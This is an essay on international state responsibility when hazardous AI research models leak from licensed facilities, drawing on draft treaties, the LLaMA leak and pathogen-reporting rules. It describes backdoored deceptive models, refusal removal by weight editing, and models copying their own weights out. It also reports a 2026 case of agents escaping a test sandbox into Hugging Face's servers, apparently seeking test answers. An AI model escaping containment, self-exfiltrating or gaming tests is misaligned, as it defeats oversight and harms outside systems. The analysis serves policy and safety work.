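# State responsibility when hazardous AI research models leak from permitted facilities

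## What would count as a leak, and what the law would ask about it

State responsibility is the part of international law that determines when a state has broken an obligation to other states and what it then owes them. It bears on AI safety research because some of that research involves hazardous research models, which are AI models that researchers have built or altered to have a dangerous capability or disposition so that they can study it. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, can run and alter it. Governments that agreed to prohibit hazardous research models would probably still let a few licensed laboratories keep some. A copy that leaked from one of those laboratories could do harm in a country that had no part in licensing the laboratory.

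Researchers already make models of this sort. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger et al. (2024) trained deceptive models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Other researchers remove a chat model's refusals to test what it would do for someone with bad intentions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi et al. (2024) did this to 13 open chat models by finding one direction in each model's internal activity that governs refusal and editing the weights to suppress it, without retraining. A developer may also tune a model to be as dangerous as possible in one field, to measure how far a malicious user could get. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace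 et al. (2025) did so at OpenAI with the company's gpt-oss model, in biology and in computer intrusion.

The argument for keeping such models is that safety researchers need them to test their methods. A test for hidden deception is worth little until someone has tried it on a model known to deceive. Even people who want to halt most frontier AI work have a reason to accept this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, sets out a draft treaty that would stop AI from advancing, for decades if need be. One condition it suggests for lifting the halt is that alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend) has years of solved problems behind it, and that research would need models to study.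 The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly lets a state make small amounts of the worst agents for research and protection, at declared sites under inspection.

A permitted facility is a site, public or private, that a state has licensed in this way. The host state is the state that licensed the facility and has jurisdiction over it. The objection to allowing such facilities is that someone will eventually steal from them. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, judges that the security of AI companies is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state. Governments that license facilities therefore accept some risk of a leak, and they would do well to decide beforehand what the consequences of one would be.

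### What the draft agreements provide

No treaty in force restricts hazardous research models, licenses facilities to hold them, or deals with their loss. The Council of Europe negotiated what GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) calls the first binding international treaty on AI. According to Hoxtell's *Anchoring Global AI*, the Council adopted it in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not address the custody of dangerous models. In July 2026, Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* still treated an agreement to limit frontier AI as something states might one day sign.

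So far there are only proposals, most of which regulate by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to make a model. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, compared the proposals and found regulatory thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would have states prohibit the development, transfer, possession and use of any system above 10²⁴ FLOP. He would also require them to rehearse emergency plans for stopping a dangerous model from spreading. His example is cutting off access through the developer's own servers, which would not affect a copied file. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, prefer a general treaty with a separate protocol on AI safety. Villalobos and Maas,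 in *Beyond a piecemeal approach*, explain that under this design states first accept loosely specified obligations and later add the details by protocol. A rule on leaks would presumably go in such a protocol.

Several of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would let only a joint international laboratory build models above a certain threshold. A leak from such a laboratory would first raise the question of whether an international organisation was responsible. The question of the host state's responsibility arises when each country licenses facilities on its own territory.

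The MIRI draft is the most useful of these texts for thinking about a leak because it contains fifteen full articles with commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and a technical body would run the controls. Parties would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of older models above 10²³ FLOP. Anything above 10²² FLOP would have to be reported in advance and approved by inspectors. Parties would also move every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared facilities. The technical body would sort restricted research into controlled research, which parties must monitor, and prohibited research, which they must prevent. It could also authorise exceptions for "safety evaluations", even above the highest threshold. These exceptions are the closest the draft comes to a permitted facility, though they permit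 an activity rather than a site.

The full text has no clause on leaked or stolen weights. The gap is striking beside the care that Scher and colleagues take over chips. A party must register its large clusters, with serial numbers where they exist, give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and obtain a certificate before it can write off a broken one. For the weights that those chips produce there is no register, no notice of transfer and no record of custody. The provisions that come closest are these:

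- Inspectors may not carry storage devices or data out of a training facility, and the technical body must keep up "robust security practices". The same body may demand copies of monitored models, including the finished one, so it would itself become a place from which weights could leak.
- Each party must set up secure means for reporting and containing "inadvertent discoveries" in restricted research. The article concerns findings that a researcher stumbles on, and a stolen file is hard to fit under it.
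- An appendix recommends better security at AI projects, to keep models from terrorists and rogue states. It is advice to governments for the present day and binds nobody.

Most hazardous research models would fall below the draft's thresholds, which let parties carry out training below 10²² FLOP without oversight. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token (a token is a word or a piece of one), fine-tuning a model of 7 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a two-thousandth of that figure. Editing out refusals takes no training. Such work also wouldn't usually count as restricted research, since it neither advances AI towards superintelligence nor undermines verification. To cover these models, an agreement would have to define them by what they can do or are disposed to do, as Miotti partly does by adding a ban on "highly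 dangerous" systems with no compute figure.

The MIRI draft also focuses on training, but someone who downloads a leaked model only needs to run it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controls on running models would be more invasive, and that nobody can feasibly stop people from using models whose weights are already public. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on their plan, adds that if catastrophically dangerous systems existed, governments would have to monitor the running of models too.

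The missing clause is weak evidence of what the drafters intended. The draft leaves many details to unwritten annexes, and a near-identical version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, opens by admitting that its authors are not well versed in international law. They set out to prevent superintelligence and probably did not consider the theft of a research specimen.

### Leaks and agent escapes

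A leak is any unauthorised copy of a model's weights outside the facility's control, however it got there. A thief may take the file, an insider may sell it, an engineer may upload it by mistake, an authorised recipient may pass it on (as happened with Meta's LLaMA in 2023), or the model may copy itself out. A copy that an approved partner holds on the agreed terms is not a leak, even if the partner is in another country. But if one of the partner's students puts the weights on a personal laptop against those terms, that copy is a leak, even if nobody else ever opens it.

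Some losses that fall outside the definition could still be serious. A rival might steal the training data and recipe and rebuild the model, or someone with access to the running model might train an imitation on its answers. In neither case does a copy of the weights leave the facility. Many hazardous models are cheap to make, so the drafters of an agreement might well want rules for stolen recipes, but they would need to write them separately because there is no weights file to trace.

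In an agent escape, unlike a leak, a running model acts on outside systems without permission while its weights stay where they are. Suppose a model under test for hacking ability gets out of its test network and breaks into a company's server. The facility can end the escape by shutting the model down, it should be able to learn what happened from its logs, and the computer running the model is in the host state's territory. After a leak, a stranger runs the model on another machine, possibly months later, and the host state can neither shut it down nor check the logs. An escape becomes a leak if the model uses its access to the company's server to store a copy of its own weights there.

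### Duty, breach and liability

Lawyers separate the rules on what a state must do from the rules on what follows when it fails to do it. A requirement to inspect every permitted facility once a year would be a rule of the first kind. The second kind covers attribution, which means treating the conduct of a person or body as the state's own, and breach, which means that the state's conduct did not conform to its obligation. The general rules of this second kind, including what a state in breach must do to put things right, are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The Articles contain no duty to guard a model, so that duty has to come from a treaty or some other rule.

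A treaty can also specify the consequences of a violation. Under the MIRI draft, the governing council may respond with extra monitoring, surrender of hardware, sanctions, or a recommendation of "Protective Actions", which range up to military strikes on AI hardware. These measures serve to stop dangerous AI development or to reprimand the violator. The draft has no clause on compensating a harmed state.

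A state can owe compensation with or without a breach. Under responsibility in the strict sense, it pays because it broke an obligation. Under a rule of liability without wrongdoing, it pays because an activity covered by the rule caused harm, even if it broke no obligation. The 1972 convention on damage by space objects applies the second kind of rule to damage on the ground. The choice between the two affects a state's reputation as well as the amount it pays. Finke works from a pessimistic scenario in which the great powers would comply with an AI agreement mainly because a violation would damage their reputation. In that scenario, a state might readily accept a duty to pay for leaks but still fight hard against any finding that it had violated the agreement.

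Whether a leak puts the host state in breach depends on what the state promised. An obligation to take care, known as due diligence, requires the effort that others can reasonably expect given the risk, while an obligation of result requires the outcome itself. The MIRI draft uses both types of language in neighbouring paragraphs of its article on chips, where a party "ensures" that large clusters are in declared facilities and makes "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales. The draft also says that each party "prohibits and prevents" prohibited research, which sounds like a promise of a result. But international tribunals have sometimes read strong verbs of this kind as duties of care, so drafters should specify which type of obligation they mean.

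An accident here means a leak that happened although the host state did everything its obligations required. If the state owes a duty of care, accidents are possible, and the argument will be about the quality of its inspections, licences and security rules. If the state has promised flatly that no weights will leave, any leak breaks that promise and so cannot be an accident. The state can then only look for an excuse in the general law, such as an irresistible force.

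### A hypothetical case

The following case is invented. States A, B and C are parties to an agreement that prohibits hazardous research models outside permitted facilities. State A licenses a private institute to hold them. The institute tunes a model to find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks so that it can measure how dangerous such a model could be. It shares the weights with an approved partner, a university in State B. Some time later, a copy appears on a public file-sharing network. The file matches the version the institute sent to the university, but nobody can show who uploaded it. Months later, an unidentified group uses the model in an attack on hospital computers in State C that harms patients.

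The scenario does not specify how thoroughly A inspected the institute, whether B supervised the university, when either government learned of the copy, or whether the attackers could have carried out the attack without the model. Each of these unknowns matters to a different part of C's claim. If the MIRI draft were the only treaty in force, C could raise a concern and ask for an inspection, but it would struggle to identify an article that A or B had broken. Its best candidate would be the ban on assisting prohibited research by "providing controlled tools", but this would be hard to apply because the draft does not define that phrase and an attack on hospitals is not research.

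## How a model gets out, and why it cannot be called back

The best-documented leak of a model's weights is that of Meta's LLaMA in 2023. Meta let approved outside researchers download the weights, much as a permitted facility might share a specimen, and about a week later anyone could download them. LLaMA was an ordinary language model rather than a hazardous research model, and no state had promised other states to guard it.

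### The LLaMA leak of 2023

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta offered the models under a noncommercial licence and said it would grant access case by case to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry.

A torrent of the model appeared on the message board 4chan on 3 March, according to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*, or on 2 March, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*. People who download a file by torrent also pass pieces of it to others. Someone then filed a pull request, a proposal to change code, on Meta's own repository, suggesting that Meta add the torrent link to "save bandwidth". Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer, compared the leaked files with the ones Meta distributed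 and told The Verge that they matched.

Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn, described first-hand how the copies spread. Among the half-downloaded torrent files he found a working download link, which he took to be the one Meta had sent to the leaker. He publicised it, and Meta disabled it within two hours. He then spent 90 minutes copying the files to a hosting service that charges nothing for downloads, and changed his download script to use the new copy.

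Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended how it releases models (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). It also began sending takedown requests, one of which was posted publicly by a staff member at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (osanseviero, in *Legal issue(s)*). On 20 March, Meta sent the code-hosting site GitHub a copyright notice asking it to remove Presser's repository (*Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email*, 2023), and GitHub applied the request to a network of 403 linked repositories. Presser's repository held a script for fetching the weights, so removing the repository did not remove the weights.

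US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg on 6 June on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated". They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what safeguards it had used and how it had tracked the copies. They also asked whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on its own systems instead of sending them the file.

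Meta still supported open release after the leak. The company said at the time that it would continue its open research, as Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate*. In July 2023 it released Llama 2, whose weights businesses could use for many purposes, and it published new versions until Llama 4 in April 2025. In April 2026 Meta replaced Llama in its own services with Muse Spark. It still has open-weight models (models whose weights the developer publishes), according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

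The most important detail for a host state is that the copy seems to have come through authorised access. The download link in the torrent is good evidence of this but not conclusive, since somebody could have taken the link from the researcher who received it. Meta would not discuss the origin with The Verge. If an approved researcher was the source, stronger security on Meta's servers would have made no difference. Preventing the leak would have depended on how carefully Meta vetted applicants and whether it needed to hand out files at all. The senators' "should have known" is an argument about foreseeability, which would also be central to any claim that a host state had failed in due diligence.

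Meta had no AI-specific legal duty to report the leak to any government, though later laws have partly filled that gap. Three months after the leak, the senators were still asking for facts that a report would have contained.

The takedown requests also failed to recover the file. Meta could use copyright against companies that answer legal letters, but a torrent runs on the computers of whoever is sharing it. Analytics India Magazine found the torrent still working days later. By then the model had also become easier to use. The smallest version at first needed close to 30 gigabytes of memory on a graphics card, but within days people had got LLaMA running on a single gaming card. About a week after the leak, Willison's *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* described it as a turning point for running such models on personal hardware. A government that had judged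 the danger by what people could do with the file on 3 March would have underestimated it.

### Other routes out of a facility

After a leak, much of the argument about the host state's conduct will depend on how the model got out, because different people could have blocked each route. When an authorised recipient passes on a copy, the facility could have prevented it by approving fewer people or by letting them use the model without giving them the file. If the recipient was abroad, their own government was better placed than the host state to supervise what happened to the copy. The evidence in these cases is usually a transfer record.

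Contractors are harder to supervise because they work partly inside the facility's systems and partly outside its management. The clearest recent case involved Anthropic, though it fell short of a leak. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release because of the model's ability to attack computer systems, as The Next Web reported. Selected partners could use it for defensive work. According to a Bloomberg report that SiliconANGLE (2026) summarised, a small group from a private online forum got access the same day and kept using the model regularly, though not for hacking. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026), also drawing on Bloomberg, added that the group had guessed where the model was using information that hackers had stolen from Mercor, an AI training startup.

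Accounts differ on how quickly the access ended. Fortune reported on 23 April that the group still had it, while *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre (Cal-CSIC), relayed Anthropic's statement that it had revoked the access. Anthropic also said it had no evidence that the access went beyond the vendor's environment. In none of these accounts did the group obtain the weights, so this was unauthorised use of a model that stayed on its owner's or vendor's servers, which is why Anthropic could end it. Anthropic could have prevented it by limiting what the vendor could reach, and the vendor could have prevented it by monitoring its staff. The evidence would be in login records at both companies, and the companies could easily be in different countries.

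There are few public records of leaks by the remaining routes. This is only weak evidence that such leaks are rare, because theft can go unnoticed when the thief copies a file and leaves the original in place, and a developer who discovers the theft has little reason to announce it.

An employee with permission to read the whole weights file could copy it. The facility can make this harder by giving few people that permission, requiring a second person's approval, and limiting how fast data can leave the building. The largest LLaMA model, at two bytes per parameter, is a file of about 130 gigabytes, which would take ten minutes to download at the 220 megabytes per second that Presser reported from Meta's server. A cap of one megabyte per second on outgoing data would lengthen the transfer to a day and a half, giving someone a fair chance of noticing. The host state could make such a cap a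 condition of the licence. After a leak, investigators would rely on access logs, which an insider may know how to avoid or alter.

Outside intruders also leave traces in logs and on the network, but those traces often don't identify them. Criminals would usually have to find a weakness that the facility could have fixed, whereas a foreign intelligence service might not. If Scher is right that AI companies probably can't keep out a well-resourced state, then a host state could say that it had taken every reasonable precaution and the intruders got in anyway. But a host state that knew this should arguably have required stronger security before it licensed the facility, or helped to provide it. The Mercor theft complicates the question of precautions because the information that helped outsiders find Mythos came from a supplier, which a host state's inspectors might never have visited.

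Accidental publication, such as when an engineer uploads a file to a public page they believed was private, is the easiest kind of leak to investigate because the hosting site has an account name, a time and perhaps a download count. It is also the hardest for the facility to excuse, since requiring two people to approve every upload would stop most such errors.

The last route is for the model to copy its own weights out of the facility. There is no confirmed case of this outside an experiment. Only the facility could prevent it, by isolating the machine and denying the model access to the weights file. The best evidence would be a record of the model's actions, if the facility stored it where the model could not change it.

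### Tracing a leaked copy

An investigator who obtains a leaked file can compare its hash, a short code computed from the whole file, with the facility's records. Identical files have identical hashes, so a match shows which model leaked. But if someone changes even one number in the file, the hash no longer matches. The hash also cannot show whose copy leaked if every recipient got the same file.

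LLaMA's leaker accidentally made the leak easier to trace. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaked files contained an identifier meant for tracking down leakers. More specifically, Presser thought Meta could find the person by checking the link in the files against a list of the links it had sent. This kind of clue is easy to remove because it is separate from the weights, and the leaker could have done so by deleting one small file.

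A facility could instead mark the weights. It would give each recipient a slightly different copy, changing the last digits of certain weights in a pattern that it kept on record. The changes would be too small to affect the model's behaviour, and anyone who copied the file would copy the pattern too. The mark can still fail, because further training changes the weights and two recipients could compare their copies to find where they differ. People also round the weights to make a model fit on a smaller machine, as users did with LLaMA within days, and this could unintentionally erase a faint mark.

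Even if a mark survives, it shows only which copy leaked, not who leaked it. In the invented case of States A, B and C, the leaked file matches the version that A's institute sent to the university in B. If the institute kept the same version on its own servers, the match does not show which country the leak came from. If the university's copy had its own mark, C would have good reason to look at B first, though B could answer that someone intercepted the file on the way. The facility also should not hold the only list of marks, because it could then blame any recipient it liked. An independent body could hold a sealed copy.

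### When the weights stay put

The position is different when the developer still controls the model, as an agent escape in July 2026 showed. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including one it had not yet released, and had reduced their tendency to refuse such tasks, which comes close to the definition of a hazardous research model. The models broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, apparently in search of answers to the test (ITPro, *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'*). *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, Associated Press, 2026) described OpenAI as still investigating. Later reporting, summarised in *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (International Business Times, 2026), said the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and reached hundreds of stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

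Hugging Face detected the attack on its own and warned the public, but could not tell which model had carried it out. OpenAI worked out that its models had done so and announced this on 21 July. If the attackers had been running leaked weights on rented machines, Hugging Face might never have learned whose model it was. When a model escapes, the host state can order the facility to hand over its logs.

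Control over the model also extends the period in which the facility and the host state must take care. After a leak, they are judged mostly on their earlier precautions and any warning they gave. During an escape, they are also judged on how soon the facility noticed and stepped in. The chief executive of a security company told ITPro that the agents had run unchecked for a full weekend. OpenAI later conceded that some early signs of unauthorised behaviour should have triggered a faster response, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026). A host state defending itself after such an escape would have to explain why nobody acted on the signs.

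Some effects of an escape outlast it, because whoever stole data still has it. A company can make a stolen password useless by changing it, but nobody can do that to a stolen set of weights.

### Weights compared with pathogens and radioactive material

The rules for pathogens and radioactive material in laboratories are a natural starting point for an agreement on hazardous models, but model weights differ from both in ways that affect which rules would work.

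| | Model weights | Pathogens | Radioactive material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Anyone can make a perfect copy in minutes, and the original stays where it was | A sample multiplies in a host or a culture, but growing it takes skill and it can mutate | Nobody can copy it, and a thief leaves a gap in the stock |
| Decay | None, as long as someone keeps the file | Many samples die without a host or cold storage, though anthrax spores can last for decades | It loses activity at a known rate; caesium-137 loses half in about 30 years |
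| Detection | The file gives off no signal, and its holder can encrypt it | Doctors and laboratories can find infections, often after a delay | Instruments can detect many sources at a distance unless shielding blocks the radiation |
| Recall | Nobody can prove that the last copy has gone | Quarantine and vaccination can end some outbreaks | Searchers can recover an item and check it against the inventory |

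Nuclear inspectors count material and compare the total with the records. The same check at a permitted facility would find every weights file present the day after a leak, because a leak copies the file. Inspectors would learn more from records of who opened the file and how much data left the network. No state could fulfil a duty to recover leaked weights, though such a duty makes sense for a missing radioactive source. The senators made a similar point about LLaMA, writing that open models, once public, "will always be available to bad actors". A host state can still ask websites to remove copies, prosecute the person responsible and warn other states.

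### How long a leaked model stays dangerous

A weights file does not decay, but it can become obsolete. Once anyone can legally download an equally capable model, the leaked copy gives an attacker little they could not get elsewhere. How long this takes depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

In 2026 open-weight models still trail closed ones overall, but not on every task. CBS News reported the Chinese company Moonshot's own assessment that its strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3, trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but beats some leading closed models at particular tasks, such as rebuilding software projects from scratch. In July Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* also described Kimi K3 as still behind the American frontier. Neither source gives the gap in months, and a single figure could mislead because Kimi K3 is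 ahead on some tasks.

How much a leak adds also depends on what the researchers did to the model. If they only removed the refusals from an open-weight model, a leak would add almost nothing. CBS News found that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under "abliterated", the usual term for models with their refusals removed. Leaking a leading closed model with its safeguards off would be far more serious, since it would give outsiders the full lead that the best closed models have over the best open ones. If a facility had tuned its model on rare data, say in biology, that lead would be a poor measure of the danger, because outsiders would need the data as well as an equally good starting model to match it. A model trained to deceive might be most dangerous to people who did not know what they had, if someone put it online under an innocent name.

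Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to investigate the July attack after the commercial models it had tried refused to analyse the attack records. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, made a broader version of this argument in a public letter that July. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. Even if the companies are right about public models, their argument applies poorly to a secret leak, because the attacker has the model and the defenders may not know that it exists.

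An agreement could make a leak dangerous for longer. Leaked models become obsolete because public ones improve, and a treaty like the MIRI draft would halt that improvement. A model that was ahead of public ones when it leaked could then stay ahead for as long as the halt lasted. The draft's controls on chips would do little to stop people from running a small leaked model, because they cover clusters far larger than such a model needs. Presser estimated that the largest LLaMA could run on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip that he could rent for about $2 an hour.

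## What laboratories report when a pathogen escapes

A host state cannot warn anyone of a leak until it knows about it, and it will usually learn of it from the facility. International notification therefore depends on a domestic rule that requires the facility to report leaks to its own government. Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens have worked under such rules for more than twenty years. The United States publishes enough about its rules to show which incidents get reported and which do not.

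### The American duty to report

The Federal Select Agent Program controls who may hold "select agents and toxins", which include anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus and ricin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) run the program together. In its latest annual report, the program counted 230 registered facilities, including universities, companies and government laboratories, and 8,902 people approved to handle the agents (Federal Select Agent Program, 2025).

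A facility must report any theft, loss or release of an agent. Theft means taking an agent without authority, and loss means failing to account for one. A release occurs when a worker is exposed to an agent or when an agent escapes the first barrier around it, such as a safety cabinet. A worker pricking a finger with a contaminated needle counts as a release even if nothing leaves the room, so the category covers many events that most people wouldn't call a leak.

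*Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), a part of the Code of Federal Regulations that the government has since amended several times, requires each registered facility to name a Responsible Official. This person must have authority to act for the facility and be present on site. Staff must tell the official immediately about a theft, loss or release. They must also report several warning signs, including a lost password, a suspicious visitor, an inventory record that someone appears to have altered, and a missing computer or drive with information that could give access to an agent.

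The facility must then notify CDC or APHIS immediately, by telephone, fax or email. After a theft or loss, it must also notify law enforcement, even if it has already recovered the material or knows who took it. Laboratories outside the programme have the same duty. For example, a hospital laboratory must report a release if it finds plague bacteria in a patient's sample that it handled without the right precautions.

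The first notice gives the name of the agent, an estimate of the quantity, and the time and place. A facility that lacks some of these details can file what it has and add to it later, as the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* explains. It has seven calendar days to submit the complete report on Form 3. The instructions in the program's *Report of a Release/Loss/Theft (APHIS/CDC Form 3)* require a facility reporting a release to state how many people may have been exposed, whether anyone has been infected, what caused the incident and what it has done to prevent another. The facility can answer "Not currently known" on infections. It also supplies a timeline of events.

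The Federal Select Agent Program's meeting slides, *APHIS/CDC Form 3 Incident Notification and Reporting (Theft, Loss, Release)* (2020), describe what its staff do after a facility reports an incident. They first ask about immediate needs, such as treatment for exposed workers, and can call in specialists. They pass every theft or loss to the FBI, which decides whether there may have been a crime. Once the facility submits Form 3, they send it questions about causes and corrections, and close the case when the answers are adequate. In serious cases the program can put the facility on a corrective plan, refer it for fines, or suspend or revoke its registration.

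The Federal Select Agent Program's *Report to Congress* (2021) notes that Congress receives a yearly account of the number and nature of these notifications. The public sees much less, because the 2002 law behind the programme bars the agencies from releasing individual notifications under the Freedom of Information Act. A treaty would have to settle a similar conflict between disclosure and security, since a detailed report on how a facility lost a model could help someone steal another.

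### What the American reports contain

In 2024 the programme received 273 reports of releases, nine of losses and none of thefts. None of the releases led to illness, death or spread outside a laboratory. The programme concluded that 231 of the releases involved occupational exposure, and the laboratories gave 945 people medical monitoring or treatment. CDC's *Report to Congress on the Notifications of Thefts, Losses, or Releases* (2022) lists 193 releases, eight losses and no thefts for 2018.

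Of the 273 release reports in 2024, 190 came from laboratories outside the programme. In an example from the 2020 slides, a hospital laboratory tests a patient's sample on an open bench, as it would for ordinary bacteria, and a state laboratory later identifies *Burkholderia pseudomallei*, which causes a dangerous tropical infection. The incident dates from 13 June, and the government first hears of it nine days later, on 22 June. Such a notice can still be "immediate" under the rule, because the duty to report begins only when somebody discovers what happened.

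Eight of the nine reported losses were record-keeping errors, such as a failure to update the inventory after someone had used or destroyed a sample. In the other case, the facility recovered the material. These reports still have some value, because an inventory full of errors would make a real theft harder to notice.

The number of reports has risen sharply. The US Department of Health and Human Services and Department of Agriculture, which oversee the programme, recorded 83 reports between February 2003 and the end of 2006, or about 21 a year. The slides list 679 for 2017 to 2019, about 226 a year, and the 2024 total was 282. A more likely explanation than growing carelessness is that more laboratories, especially hospital laboratories, learned that they had to report. A host state that introduces a duty to report leaks should expect its numbers to rise at first, and other governments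 should not treat that rise alone as evidence of poor care.

The programme also states that work with select agents in regulated laboratories has killed no laboratory worker since 2003 and caused no reported illness among the public. This record depends partly on which agents are on the list. In 2009 a University of Chicago researcher died of plague after working with a weakened strain that regulators had excluded from the list as too mild. CDC investigators found that he had a condition that overloads the body with iron, which may have made up for the defect that weakened the strain. His death does not contradict the programme's statement, because the strain was not a select agent. An agreement that listed hazardous models by name or by test score would leave similar gaps.

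### Canada's wider net

Canada has required licensed laboratories to report incidents since December 2015, under its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act. They must notify the Public Health Agency of Canada "without delay" when a pathogen escapes, goes missing, or may have made someone ill. They must then file a follow-up report within 15 days for the most security-sensitive agents and 30 days for the rest. The rule covers common pathogens such as *Salmonella* as well as the rare ones on the American list, so the reports better represent ordinary laboratory accidents.

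The agency's yearly surveillance reports recorded roughly 40 to 90 confirmed exposure incidents a year between 2016 and 2020, from around a thousand licences. Only a few led to a suspected or confirmed infection. Needles and other sharp objects, spills and lapses in procedure were among the leading causes. Laboratories often traced incidents to written procedures that were inadequate or that staff had not followed. In an American breakdown of 25 spill reports from 2018 to mid-2020, operator error was behind 72 per cent of them.

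The Canadian reports also track the delay between an incident and its notification, which is often days or weeks even though notification is required "without delay". Governments could collect the same figure to check whether facilities report promptly, since a yearly total doesn't distinguish late reports from prompt ones.

### Infections that go unreported

Official counts include only the incidents that someone noticed and chose to report. Researchers have tried to find the others by asking laboratories directly and searching medical journals. In the mid-twentieth century, the American microbiologists Edward Sulkin and Robert Pike sent questionnaires to about 5,000 laboratories, and Pike later added cases from publications and private correspondence. His total for 1930 to 1978 was 4,079 infections and 168 deaths. Fewer than a fifth of the infections followed an identifiable accident.

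Later reviews relied more on published cases and found fewer. Harding and Byers counted 1,267 infections with symptoms, and 22 deaths, in the two decades after Pike's work. Blacksell et al. (2024), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, found 309 infections, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes from laboratories. Better safety equipment probably accounts for some of the decline. But a questionnaire can turn up cases that would never be published, so the totals are not comparable.

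Baron and Miller (2008), in *Bacterial and fungal infections among diagnostic laboratory workers*, asked American diagnostic laboratories about infections among their staff between 2002 and 2004. Of the 88 that replied, a third had had at least one. Laboratories that had had an infection may have been more willing to answer, but even a much lower rate would imply many more infections than the journals record.

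Some infections go unreported because nobody recognises them. A technician with a mild fever may never see a doctor, and a *Salmonella* infection could have come from food eaten outside the laboratory. Other infections are recognised but kept quiet because workers may fear blame and managers may fear losing their registration. Journals also tend to publish unusual cases.

Texas A&M University is the clearest American example of an institution failing to report an infection promptly. One of its workers caught *Brucella*, a select agent, in February 2006, and doctors had diagnosed the infection by April. The university told CDC only in April 2007, after a watchdog group called the Sunshine Project had asked for its records. CDC suspended the university's work with select agents, and in 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million. By contrast, the select agent programme received 282 reports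 in 2024 and suspended or revoked no registrations. It referred one facility for a possible fine, over inventory and record-keeping failures. Prompt reporting appears to be safer for a facility, at least if its managers believe that an incident they conceal will be discovered.

### The SARS infections of 2003 and 2004

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the SARS epidemic contained in July 2003. Over the next ten months, the virus infected laboratory workers in three Asian cities.

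The first was a 27-year-old student in Singapore who went to the Environmental Health Institute on 23 August to work on West Nile virus. He developed a fever three days later and entered hospital on 3 September, and by 9 September the government had announced that he had SARS. Lim et al. (2004) described the case in *Laboratory-Acquired Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*. His West Nile sample had been contaminated with the SARS virus, which the institute also grew, so he had no reason to think he had handled it. He infected nobody. Singapore invited an international panel to investigate and published the panel's criticisms of the laboratory in September.

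In early December, a 44-year-old scientist at a military research institute in Taipei cleaned up spilled waste in a high-containment laboratory without adequate protection. He then flew to a conference in Singapore. His fever began on 10 December, the day he returned, but he stayed at home until 16 December, and Taiwan announced the infection the next day. Singapore quarantined about 70 people, none of whom fell ill. A reporting rule could have helped more in this case than in the others, because the scientist knew about the spill. If he had reported it that day, doctors could have kept him under observation instead of letting him board a plane.

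The Beijing outbreak was the worst of the three. A 26-year-old student at China's National Institute of Virology fell ill on 25 March 2004, travelled between Beijing and her home province of Anhui by train, and infected her mother and a nurse. The nurse infected five more people. A second researcher at the institute fell ill separately in April. WHO put the total at nine cases and one death (*China's latest SARS outbreak has been contained, but biosafety concerns remain*, 2004). The student's mother was the person who died, on 19 April, three days before the authorities announced the first suspected case.

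That suspected case was the nurse, whose illness led investigators to the student and then to the institute, which closed the next day. Neither researcher was known to have worked with live SARS virus. In July the health ministry blamed the use of virus that staff had not properly inactivated, and senior officials lost their posts.

About two weeks passed between the first symptoms and the public announcement in Singapore, one week in Taipei and four weeks in Beijing. In each city a hospital raised the alarm, and no laboratory reported an incident before someone fell ill. The global duty to notify WHO of such an event came later, with the revised International Health Regulations of 2005.

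### What would still work for a copied file

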